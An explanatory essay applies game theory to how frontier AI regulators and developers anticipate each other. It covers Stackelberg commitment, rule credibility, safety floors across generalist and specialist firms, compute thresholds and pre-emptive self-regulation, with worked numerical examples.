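# How AI regulators and developers anticipate each other when rules are made

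## How rules for frontier AI are made and what each side must predict

Frontier AI usually means the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that bind the companies that develop these models, and bills are pending in the US Congress. Such laws take months or years to write, and the companies keep building in the meantime. Lawmakers therefore need some idea of how companies will react to a rule when they decide how demanding to make it, and companies need some idea of which rule is coming when they decide how much to spend on safety.

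Game theory studies choices like these, where the result of one party's decision depends on what another party decides. The *Game Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the outcome may be one that no player intended. Most of the models relevant to rule-making come from economics and political science and were not developed for AI. An exception is *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2023), which treats AI companies and regulatory agencies as the two players of one game.

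### The parties

From here on, "regulator" means any public body that makes binding rules for AI. This includes legislatures, which made the first binding rules for frontier AI. Legislatures rarely write all the rules themselves. The GW Regulatory Studies Center explains that US statutes often state broad goals and leave agencies to fill in the details. New York's frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, gives rule-making power to a new state office, so the statute does not contain every rule a company will have to follow.

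A developer is a company that trains frontier models. The RAISE Act defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Zhang and colleagues assume that companies want the highest return from selling AI, while agencies want to limit the harm it does without stifling innovation. These aims are different but not opposed, so some rules are better for both sides than others. The assumption about companies may be too simple. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged a slower pace of AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that President Trump asked when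 the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Officials cannot tell from the executives' statements alone whether such calls are a strategy for profit or a sign that developers also want safety.

Outside groups (research nonprofits, trade associations, campaigners) supply designs, evidence and pressure, though they neither adopt rules nor have to obey them. The nonprofit Fathom (2026) says it developed the scheme of licensed private verifiers that a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set up. Some groups time their moves by what they expect officials to do. Shortly before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, a group of researchers and organisations wrote to urge active use of that power. One signatory told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that they wanted the message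 on record before the first decisions.

In December 2026, rules for frontier AI were coming from the EU, Washington and individual US states. The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, while national authorities cover most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that three bodies around the Office were active in November: an AI Board of member states, a Scientific Panel, and an Advisory Forum with commercial and non-commercial members. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which would also override some state laws, and Democrats had won both chambers for the term starting in January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Center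 for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, was testing models under voluntary agreements. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares three state laws. California's SB 53 had been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were both due to take effect at the start of 2027.

### The stages of a rule

A rule usually passes through six stages, though rule-making bodies skip some and repeat others. At each stage, someone has to act on a guess.

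| Stage | Who moves | What they can see | What they must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal talks | Officials, developers and outside groups, in no fixed order | Public statements, published research, results of voluntary tests | Officials: what developers are holding back. Developers: whether a rule is coming at all |
| Draft | Regulator | Whatever came up in the talks | How developers will answer the text, first in argument and later in their products |
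| Comment or amendment | Developers and outside groups, then the regulator | The draft, and often each other's submissions | Commenters: which arguments will change the text. Regulator: which claims about cost and feasibility are true |
| Adoption | Regulator | The comments, and current industry practice | How far developers will comply, and whether a court or a later legislature will undo the rule |
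| Compliance | Developers, then the enforcing agency | Developers: the text. Agency: reports, and whatever it can inspect | Developers: how hard the agency will enforce. Agency: what the reports leave out |
| Revision | Regulator, often after an incident or a petition | Experience under the rule | Regulator: how developers will adjust. Developers: how long the present rule will last |

US federal agencies work through these stages by a fixed procedure, which the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes for agencies in general. An agency may begin with informal conversations, or publish an advance notice that invites views before it drafts any text. For frontier AI, the informal stage has also included testing. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that developers have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards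 and Innovation evaluate models for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. These tests give officials information beyond the company's own account, and presumably show the company early on what official testers look for.

Next the agency publishes its proposal and its reasons, and usually allows 30 to 60 days for comments, or 180 days or more for complex rules. It must base the final rule on the data, expert opinion and arguments in the record, and cannot decide by counting the comments for and against. This favours whoever has new facts to add, which for frontier models is often the developer. The agency can adopt minor changes, and changes that follow logically from the proposal, without further steps. For a major change it may publish a supplemental proposal. A developer can therefore expect the final rule to be close to the proposal.

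Legislative drafts are a poorer guide to the final rules. In June 2026, Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte released a 269-page discussion draft and asked for comments before introducing any bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors then split the draft so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the parts had reached the House floor by mid-September. A developer that had commented in June had to guess both the final text and which parts would pass.

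Developers and regulators may still have to predict what a law will require after it is signed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers promised to amend it in the new year. For three months, the signed law differed from the version that would take effect. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a legal analysis from that period, advised readers to prepare for the agreed version. It gave the correct revenue threshold of $500 million, but described the harms covered as death or serious injury to 100 or more people. The final text of March 2026 sets that number at more than 50, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so specialists who knew of the deal and were trying to describe its result still got a central number wrong.

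During compliance, developers no longer have to predict the text, which is now public, but officials have to infer what developers are doing. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). One set concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the Office's informal talks on compliance. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself, but its evaluation unit had a staff of 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement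 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Uuk summarises an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. Developers have to estimate how often such a small unit will check those declarations.

Adopting a rule reduces uncertainty, but revising it later brings uncertainty back. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a category separate from general-purpose models, to December 2027 and August 2028. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the American draft's audit and transparency duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies may therefore spend early to meet a deadline that later moves, or count on a postponement that they don't get.

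### The vocabulary of games

Two numbers can represent most of what the parties decide. Strictness, r, measures how demanding the rule is, from 0 (no rule) to 100. Safety effort, d, measures how much safety developers build in, also from 0 to 100. No statute contains either number, and reducing a law to a single number loses detail. For example, New York requires reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, while Illinois adds outside audits. Whether New York or Illinois has the higher r depends on how one weighs fast reporting against audits.

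A *player* is anyone whose choices affect the outcome, such as New York's new AI office or Anthropic under the RAISE Act. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player overall. A developer's payoff might be its sales minus the cost of its safety work and the fines it expects. A *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given what the player expects the others to do. If a developer expects r = 60, and each point of shortfall costs it more in fines than it saves in safety work, its best response is at least d = 60. In an *equilibrium*, each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so r = 60 and d = 60 form an equilibrium if neither the regulator nor the developer could gain by changing only its own number.

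*Backward induction* means solving a game from the end. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe it as finding the best last move in every case, taking those moves as given, and then working out the move before. A legislature does this when it works out what developers would do under r = 40, 60 and 80 before picking one. *Commitment* means binding oneself to a later action that one may then wish to abandon. The New York lawmakers' promise to amend the RAISE Act was a commitment to the extent that breaking it would have left them worse off.

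*Private information* is something relevant that one party knows and another does not, such as a developer's unpublished test results. *Depth of reasoning* is the number of rounds a party works through in predicting what others will do, given what those others expect of it. A developer that predicts which rule officials will write has gone one round, or two if it also considers how officials expect developers to react.

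### How the order of moves sets the number of predictions

Suppose developers will match any rule up to r = 70, but beyond that they find full compliance too costly, resort to paperwork and deliver only d = 50. These invented numbers illustrate how whoever moves early has to do the predicting.

When a rule is published and fixed at 70, the developer doesn't need to predict what the regulator will do. It compares the cost of complying with the cost of falling short and chooses d = 70.

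The regulator writing that rule only has to predict how developers will respond. Let B(r) be the developers' best response to strictness r, so that B(70) = 70 and B(90) = 50. A regulator that wants as much safety effort as possible must compare values of B(r), and it picks 70 even though 90 is stricter. Zhang and colleagues call the first mover's strategy "the best response to the best response". This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it before responding.

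A developer designing a model a year before the rule exists has to predict r, which depends on what the regulator believes about B. A developer that stops after one round may reason that worried officials will demand 90, and so plan for paperwork and d = 50. After a second round, it sees that officials who expect paperwork at 90 will settle on 70, so it builds in d = 70 from the start instead of adding the missing 20 points to a finished model. The second round helps only if officials look ahead. If they write 90 without considering how developers will react, the developer has prepared for the wrong rule.

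The number of layers of prediction a player needs depends on when it moves. If each player sees the earlier moves, the last player doesn't have to predict anyone. The player before it must predict the last player's move, and the player before that must predict what the second-to-last player will predict. Adding players means more parties to predict, but not necessarily more layers. For example, a developer that operates in New York, California and Illinois must predict three regulators as well as rival developers.

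A rule usually settles some questions for developers and leaves them to predict others. The RAISE Act requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027, so they know the deadline. The state may take action against those that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to tell reporters how it would do so. Developers therefore still have to predict how the state would enforce the requirement, even though the law is already written.

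If neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, as when a legislature settles a bill's text while a developer settles the design of its next model, there is no last move to reason back from. Each side's forecast depends on the other's, without end. Equilibrium analysis ends this regress by assuming that both sides' expectations are correct. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) questions that assumption when players have few or no precedents, and points to models, such as the level-k model, in which people think only a few steps ahead. Frontier AI has few precedents. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, and at the start of that December no company had yet been subject to New York's law.

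## When the regulator commits first and developers respond

A regulator can end the mutual guessing by publishing a rule and keeping to it, which makes the regulator the leader in a Stackelberg game. Economists have used this model since the 1930s, at first to describe a firm that sets its output before a rival does. Zhang and colleagues mention that the US Federal Air Marshals later used such a game to allocate their officers.

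Their 2023 proposal treats AI governance the same way. If the regulator leads, it picks the strictness r that minimizes its loss, given the developer's best response, B(r). If both sides choose at the same time, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that a leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, but the proof applies only if the leader can bind itself to its choice.

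A developer can also lead by releasing a system and leaving officials to respond. Zhang and colleagues propose one leader for civil uses of AI and the other for safety-critical and military uses, and suggest that the choice could also depend on how capable the systems are. By the model's logic, a regulator gains most from leading where harm is irreversible, because a response after release comes too late. Officials can wait to see what goes wrong where mistakes are easy to fix.

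The proposal makes two simplifying assumptions that help the regulator. It assumes that there is only one developer, and that when two responses suit the developer equally well, the developer picks the one the regulator prefers. Officials can't count on developers to choose this way. If a thorough test and a shallow one would both satisfy a testing rule for the same cost, a developer may well run the shallow one.

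### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule requires safety level r and developers deliver level d. Delivering it costs them d², and falling short of the rule costs them another 4(r − d)² in fines and lost business. Their total cost is lowest at d = 0.8r, so they deliver 80% of what the rule requires. The regulator's loss is (100 − d)² + 0.36r², where the first term represents missing safety and the second represents the burden of the rule, such as paperwork, delayed products and enforcement costs.

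Putting d = 0.8r into the regulator's loss gives 10,000 − 160r + r², which is lowest at r = 80.

| Strictness r | Safety effort d | Loss from missing safety | Burden of the rule | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 60 | 48 | 2,704 | 1,296 | 4,000 |
| 80 | 64 | 1,296 | 2,304 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 80 | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |

A naive regulator that expected full compliance would choose an r of about 74 and incur a loss of about 3,640, barely worse than 3,600. In this example, most of the gain comes from having a rule that developers believe in, and predicting their response precisely adds little.

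### Why developers may not believe the rule

Once developers have built d = 64, the regulator loses 1,296 from the missing safety whether or not it keeps the rule. Keeping the rule adds a burden of 2,304 but no further safety, so the regulator can cut its loss from 3,600 to 1,296 by dropping it. Developers who foresee this expect no penalty, so they build nothing, and the regulator's loss is 10,000.

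Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a well-meaning government can come to want to abandon its own plan even if it makes no mistakes and learns nothing new. They wrote mainly about economic policy but also gave the example of patents. A government promises patents to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could use it freely, so the government is tempted to withdraw the protection. Inventors who expect that stop inventing. A plan is time-inconsistent if its maker will later want to abandon it only because others have already acted on it.

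A regulator that can't commit is in effect the follower. Its best response is r = 0 whatever d developers have built, and developers who know this choose d = 0. This result assumes that a rule can't change a finished product. If officials could still force changes after release, developers that moved first might voluntarily add some safety to prevent a stricter rule.

Suppose developers think there is an even chance that a rule of 80 will still be in force when it matters. They then give the penalty half its weight and build d = 53 instead of 64. If the regulator does keep the rule, their mistaken doubt raises its loss to about 4,480. If developers think the chance is one in four, they build only 40.

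A rule is credible, then, if dropping it would hurt the regulator by more than the 2,304 it would save. Procedure can make a rule harder to drop. Repealing a statute takes a new majority, while an agency can withdraw informal guidance in an afternoon. A legislature can also hand the decision to officials who care less about the burden than it does. Rogoff (1985) made this argument for appointing central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. An AI agency that gave the burden no weight would gain nothing by dropping the rule.

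Reputation can also make a regulator keep its rule. If a regulator that breaks its word is never believed again, it saves 2,304 now and loses 6,400 in every later round, the difference between 10,000 and 3,600. It therefore keeps the rule if it gives all later rounds together more than 36% of the weight it gives the present one. An official who expects to leave after the next election may not give them that much weight. If everyone knows which round is the last, developers expect the regulator to drop the rule in that round. The regulator then has no reputation to protect in the round before, so developers expect it to drop the rule then too, and so on back to the first round.

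The regulator's incentive to repeal a rule also depends on whether the benefit of the safety work would outlast the rule. A developer that has filtered dangerous material out of its training data keeps the benefit after a repeal, whereas monitoring for misuse ends when the company stops paying for it. If all 64 points came from work like monitoring, repeal would return d to zero and the loss to 10,000, so the regulator would have no reason to repeal. Developers should therefore find it easier to believe that a rule will last if it requires continuing work than if it requires a single large investment.

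The EU's record gives developers some reason to doubt its commitments. The AI Act became law in 2024, and Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note in *AI regulation* that a high-level report for the Commission's president called for the Act to be reformed that same year. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The technical standards that companies needed were late, so this isn't a clean case of time inconsistency, in which a regulator relaxes its rules once it has the safety it wanted. But a developer deciding how much to spend on the next deadline will probably consider the EU's record rather than its motives.

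### Safety floors when one company builds on another's model

The example treats developers as one player. In practice, a company such as OpenAI trains a general-purpose model, and other companies adapt it for hospitals, law firms or banks. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model how a rule for one of these companies changes what the other does. They call the company that trains the model the generalist and the company that adapts it the specialist.

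The regulator begins by announcing a minimum safety level, or floor, for the generalist, the specialist or both. The generalist then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, or stays out. The specialist sees the result and adds to it, or stays out, so the generalist has to anticipate the specialist's response. The two then share the revenue, unless either stayed out, in which case both get nothing.

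The effect is easiest to follow in the safety-only version that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari give in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a preprint of the same study. Let g be the model's safety level when the generalist hands it over, and s the safety level of the finished product. Both are on a small scale unrelated to the 0 to 100 above. Revenue equals s, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split revenue equally, the generalist earns s/2 − g² and the specialist earns s/2 − (s − g)².

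Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 of safety to whatever it receives, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The generalist faces the same trade-off and builds to a safety level of 0.25. The product's safety ends up at 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

If the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.4 for the specialist alone, the finished product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the unregulated product already cleared the floor. The specialist must reach 0.4 to sell anything, so the generalist can hand over a model with no safety work. The generalist then earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, up from 0.1875 without the floor. The specialist does all the safety work and earns only 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market.

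| Floors | Generalist builds to | Product ends at | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Generalist 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a floor on the specialist lowers safety if it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by carrying on as before. At 0.5 and above, the floor guarantees at least the unregulated level of safety. The worst floor in the range reduces the product's safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues use a floor of 0.49 in their own proof, and safety still falls even though the companies can renegotiate the revenue split after they learn of the floor.

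In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a food law that requires restaurants, but not their suppliers, to inspect every ingredient. The suppliers can then relax their own checks, because the restaurants have to catch any bad ingredients.

A regulator can avoid this effect in three ways. The first is to set a floor only for the generalist, which never lowers safety in the model, although a floor of 0.5 leaves the generalist worse off. The second is to set a floor only for the specialist, at or above the safety level the companies would have reached without regulation. At 0.6, however, the specialist earns nothing, which may drive real companies out of the market. The third is to set high enough floors for both. With floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they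 did without regulation. Adding a very low floor for the generalist to the specialist's floor is not enough. With floors of 0.1 for the generalist and 0.4 for the specialist, the product's safety still ends at 0.4, and the generalist earns 0.19, slightly more than without regulation.

Regulation can benefit companies even though it takes away some of their options. Without it, each company pays the whole cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the generalist knows that the specialist, which moves last, would break the promise. The floors make the promise enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this might explain why some companies ask for regulation. If so, the executives who call for rules could be sincere and still be acting in their companies' interest.

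In the published version, companies can invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs (the kind used here), some weak safety floor lowers safety whenever the market alone would lead both companies to invest in safety and performance. They also simulated 49,686 games under three ways of bargaining over the revenue, and found harmful floors under all three. In these simulations, the harmful floors covered a narrow range and did modest damage, while floors that helped both companies covered a wider range. The result is therefore a warning about setting a floor in the harmful range, a mistake that a regulator could easily avoid by luck.

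A cautious regulator may set a weak floor, because officials who want a feasible rule often look at what the industry already does and ask for slightly less. Once the rule exists, the regulator also can't observe what companies would do without it. And a floor that was demanding when officials wrote it can become weak if ordinary practice improves and the requirement stays the same.

How far these results apply to real AI companies depends on the model's assumptions. Laufer and colleagues say their findings show what can happen, and that they did not calibrate the model to any current regulation. In the model, customers pay more for safer products, each company knows the other's costs, and the formal results cover one generalist and one specialist. Only the companies anticipate anything, because the regulator isn't a strategic player. The model also assumes that specialists can add safety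 but can't remove it, although in a footnote to the June 2025 revision of the preprint, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge research finding that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards, especially when its weights are open.

The assumption I would press hardest is missing from that list: a unit of safety is the same whoever supplies it.

In Laufer's own example in Fast Company Middle East, however, a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model, and the base model's developer can't foresee every clinical use. If the specialist can't make up for what the generalist leaves out, weaknesses may remain when the generalist cuts back, even if the specialist passes its inspection.

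Current frontier laws mostly avoid the worst arrangement, which Laufer and his co-authors warn about. A law aimed only at companies that deploy AI would be closer to that case. California's and New York's laws bind the companies that train the largest models. The EU has duties for both general-purpose model developers and companies further downstream, but it has postponed its high-risk rules. The duties on general-purpose models remain in force, which resembles a minimum standard for their developers alone.

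### Comply, evade or leave

Instead of meeting a rule or paying for falling short, companies can also move. Lancieri and colleagues describe a game in which a government first regulates conduct within its borders. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a laxer country while still serving the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or escalates, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad.

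They give no payoffs, but an example with invented numbers shows how the government's last move determines what the developer does first. Suppose a developer earns 50 in a market, complying costs it 20 and moving its training abroad costs 5. If the government tolerates the move, the developer keeps 45, against 30 from complying. If the government escalates, the developer has to comply anyway and pay a fine of 10, which leaves it with 15. Tolerating the move lowers the government's payoff by 30 because of the harm to its citizens. If escalating would lower it by only 20, the government would escalate, so the developer complies from the start and no escalation is needed. If escalating would lower it by 40, the government would tolerate the move, so the developer moves its training. If complying would cost the developer 60 and it expects escalation, it leaves the market.

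Google Books is their example of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and European copyright law did not apply to scanning done outside Europe. They cite the US CLOUD Act of 2018 as an example of escalation. A court had ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over emails stored in Europe, and Congress responded by requiring US companies to produce data wherever they keep it.

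Evasion is easier for digital products than for cars or cement, since a government can't seize a model at the border. But Lancieri and colleagues think it is fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can escalate. The drafters of the AI Act seem to have anticipated the Google Books route. The Act covers any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based, and its preamble says that the copyright duties apply regardless of where training took place. A preamble isn't binding by itself, so a developer might still challenge this in court.

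Companies sometimes respond to a rule by withdrawing, which a regulator that expects only compliance or evasion would not predict. Google and Meta left China over its requirements, as Lancieri and colleagues recount. Withdrawal can also go further than the government asked. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East.

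Developers' responses also depend on what other governments do. A country can attract companies by offering lax rules and taking a share of the gains, as Ireland did within the EU. But a company that saves a lot by selling one product everywhere may adopt the strictest large market's rule worldwide. Apple did this when it put USB-C sockets on all new iPhones after the EU required them. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that either the EU or the United States could impose its AI rules on the world in this way, because other countries have too much at stake. They expect fragmented rules with occasional cooperation. They chose their cases, mostly from copyright, antitrust and privacy, to illustrate the game, so the cases can't show how often each outcome occurs.

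### Training compute as a test of anticipation

Several AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, a measure often called "training compute". These thresholds give a rare chance to compare what regulators expected with what developers did. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

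Regulators who chose these numbers assumed that a model trained with more compute is more capable and therefore riskier. They also had to assume that developers couldn't get the same capability with less compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended compute as a first filter because it tracks capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They advised against using it alone to decide what a developer must do. Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly.

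Development did change in late 2024. In September OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and reported that its results improved with more computing time during use, which a threshold on training doesn't count. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of its V3 model, which it described as comparable to leading closed models. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or short piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

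Lawmakers had foreseen some of this. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. These provisions reduce the incentive to stay under the threshold, but none of them counts the compute used when people run the model.

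It doesn't follow that developers were trying to avoid the thresholds. They would want cheaper training and better answers under any law. DeepSeek also faced US export controls on advanced chips, which gave it a strong reason to economise regardless of EU rules. And many developers exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI (2025), in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*, counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025, shortly before the duties began to apply. For a company competing at the frontier, the cost of evaluations and reports is probably small compared with the value of a better model.

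If developers were steering their models under a compute threshold, models would cluster just below it. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found such a cluster among French companies, many of which stop just short of the 50 employees at which stricter labour rules begin. No public study appears to have found one for AI models. This is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because there are few frontier models, and outsiders have to estimate the compute of most of them with errors large enough to hide a cluster.

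Steering below a threshold may be most likely among companies that specialise in modifying other developers' models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company generally takes on a model provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It might lose little by stopping at 30%, whereas a frontier developer would have to give up capability to stay under 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office can require companies to hand over training records, so it would have far better data than outsiders have for checking whether models cluster just below either threshold.

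## When developers act before the rule exists

Developers of frontier AI began to restrain themselves before any law required it. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* followed that December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. In these documents, each company named dangerous capabilities it would test for and safeguards it planned to add if a model had them. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such a document, became law only in September 2025.

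A company might restrain itself before any rule requires it to because it is worried about its own product, or because customers like the restraint. It might also hope that lawmakers who see it acting will leave it alone, or at least ask for less. Voluntary restraint with that aim is called pre-emptive self-regulation. It reverses the order of moves in the Stackelberg game, since the developer commits first and the people who might regulate it respond.

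### Offering slightly less than the law would demand

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) worked out when companies profit from acting before a rule exists. They modelled polluting manufacturers in a three-stage game. First, companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, if any. The choice has to be hard to undo, for instance because it is built into the plant's design. Next, consumers, who in the model both buy the product and suffer from the pollution, see what the companies have done and decide whether to organise. Organising costs them a fixed sum, and lobbying costs extra. If they organise, the companies lobby against them, and what each side spends determines how much further the law makes companies cut. Finally, the companies compete in the market, with costs that depend on how much pollution they have cut.

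The companies use backward induction to decide how much to restrain their pollution voluntarily. They work out their profit at each level of pollution control, then the result of the political contest after each level of voluntary restraint, and then choose the restraint that leaves them the most profit. Consumers have to spend money lobbying for a law but get voluntary restraint free, so they will settle for less restraint than a law would require. The companies can offer that smaller amount and also save their own lobbying costs.

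Suppose an AI law would raise developers' safety effort to 64 and cost its supporters F to pass. For simplicity, each point of effort costs developers one unit and is worth one unit to supporters. If developers have already put in v points of effort, the law adds only 64 − v, so supporters gain from passing it only if 64 − v is greater than F. Voluntary effort of 64 − F therefore removes their reason to act. Suppose also that acting without a law costs developers an extra 10 units, perhaps because some customers move to a rival that has made no such commitment.

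| Cost of passing the law (F) | Voluntary effort needed | Cost of acting first | Cost of waiting | What developers do | Resulting safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 69 | 64 | Wait for the law | 64 |
| 20 | 44 | 54 | 64 | Pre-empt | 44 |
| 60 | 4 | 14 | 64 | Pre-empt | 4 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, and no law comes | 0 |

Developers lose 74 − F by acting first, which is better than waiting when F is above 10. When F is 64 or more, supporters don't gain enough from the law to make it worth pursuing, so developers can ignore them.

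A stronger threat of regulation therefore produces more voluntary restraint only up to a point. As F falls from 64 towards 10, voluntary effort rises from nothing to 54. Below 10, it disappears, because developers expect the law whatever they do. Maxwell and colleagues find a similar pattern in their general model, but the lower limit sometimes vanishes there, because companies pre-empt regulation even when organising costs consumers nothing if lobbying itself is expensive enough. In their model, voluntary and compulsory cuts cost the same. The extra 10 added here makes waiting more attractive.

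At F = 20, the supporters end up with 44 whether they accept the voluntary effort or pay 20 for a law worth 64. Maxwell and colleagues prove a more favourable result, that consumers end up better off than if companies had done nothing and a fight had followed. In their model, voluntary pollution cuts make the law milder, but by less than the amount of the cuts, so a fight after voluntary cuts ends with cleaner companies than a fight without them. Companies that want to prevent the fight therefore have to leave consumers at least as well off as they would be if they fought after the cuts. The proof requires that each side's lobbying has little influence on how effective the other's is.

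It also treats all consumers as identical. This matters more for AI because the nonprofits that campaign for AI laws pay for the campaign, while nearly everyone benefits from a safer model. If developers pre-empt at F = 20, the campaigners save 20 and lose nothing overall, but people who would have benefited from the law without paying for it get 44 points of safety instead of 64.

Each developer also has to predict its rivals, because its best choice depends on theirs. Suppose there are five equal developers, and supporters look at their average effort, which has to reach 44. If four of them have built 44, the fifth pays 54 by joining them and 64 if it holds out and the law passes, so it joins. If the other four have built nothing, the fifth would have to supply 220 points alone, so it waits too. Everyone joining and everyone waiting are therefore both equilibria. Maxwell and colleagues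 add that a company may be tempted to let its rivals cut pollution and then enjoy the milder law that follows. They conclude that companies pre-empt in fewer cases when they can't coordinate, and that antitrust authorities should generally let an industry agree on voluntary pollution limits.

### The test on toxic chemicals

A 1986 US law required manufacturers to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and the first figures became public in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues used these reports to test whether companies cut releases more where the threat of regulation was greater. They tracked 17 chemicals in each state from 1987 to 1992. By their account, no regulation limited these chemicals at the time. Total releases of the 17 fell by 40% over that period.

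Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so the study used the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents as a stand-in. Members of these conservation groups care about pollution and are already organised, so F should be low in states with many of them. The outcome was pounds released per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries that caused most of the releases. People may join such groups because their state is dirty, or move to a state because it is clean, so a plain correlation would mislead. The study therefore used two-stage least squares, first predicting membership from education, voting and other traits of the state, then relating releases to the predicted figure.

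One more member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate about 5% below the average. This effect is modest, since the average state had 2.2 members per thousand and release rates across all states were falling by about 9% of the average each year for reasons the membership figure doesn't capture. The estimate only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. In a second regression, the reductions between 1987 and 1992 were larger in states with more members and in states that had started out dirtier. Montana was the only state whose release rate didn't converge with the rest. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that organising was still too expensive to be worthwhile in Montana, which a single copper company had long dominated.

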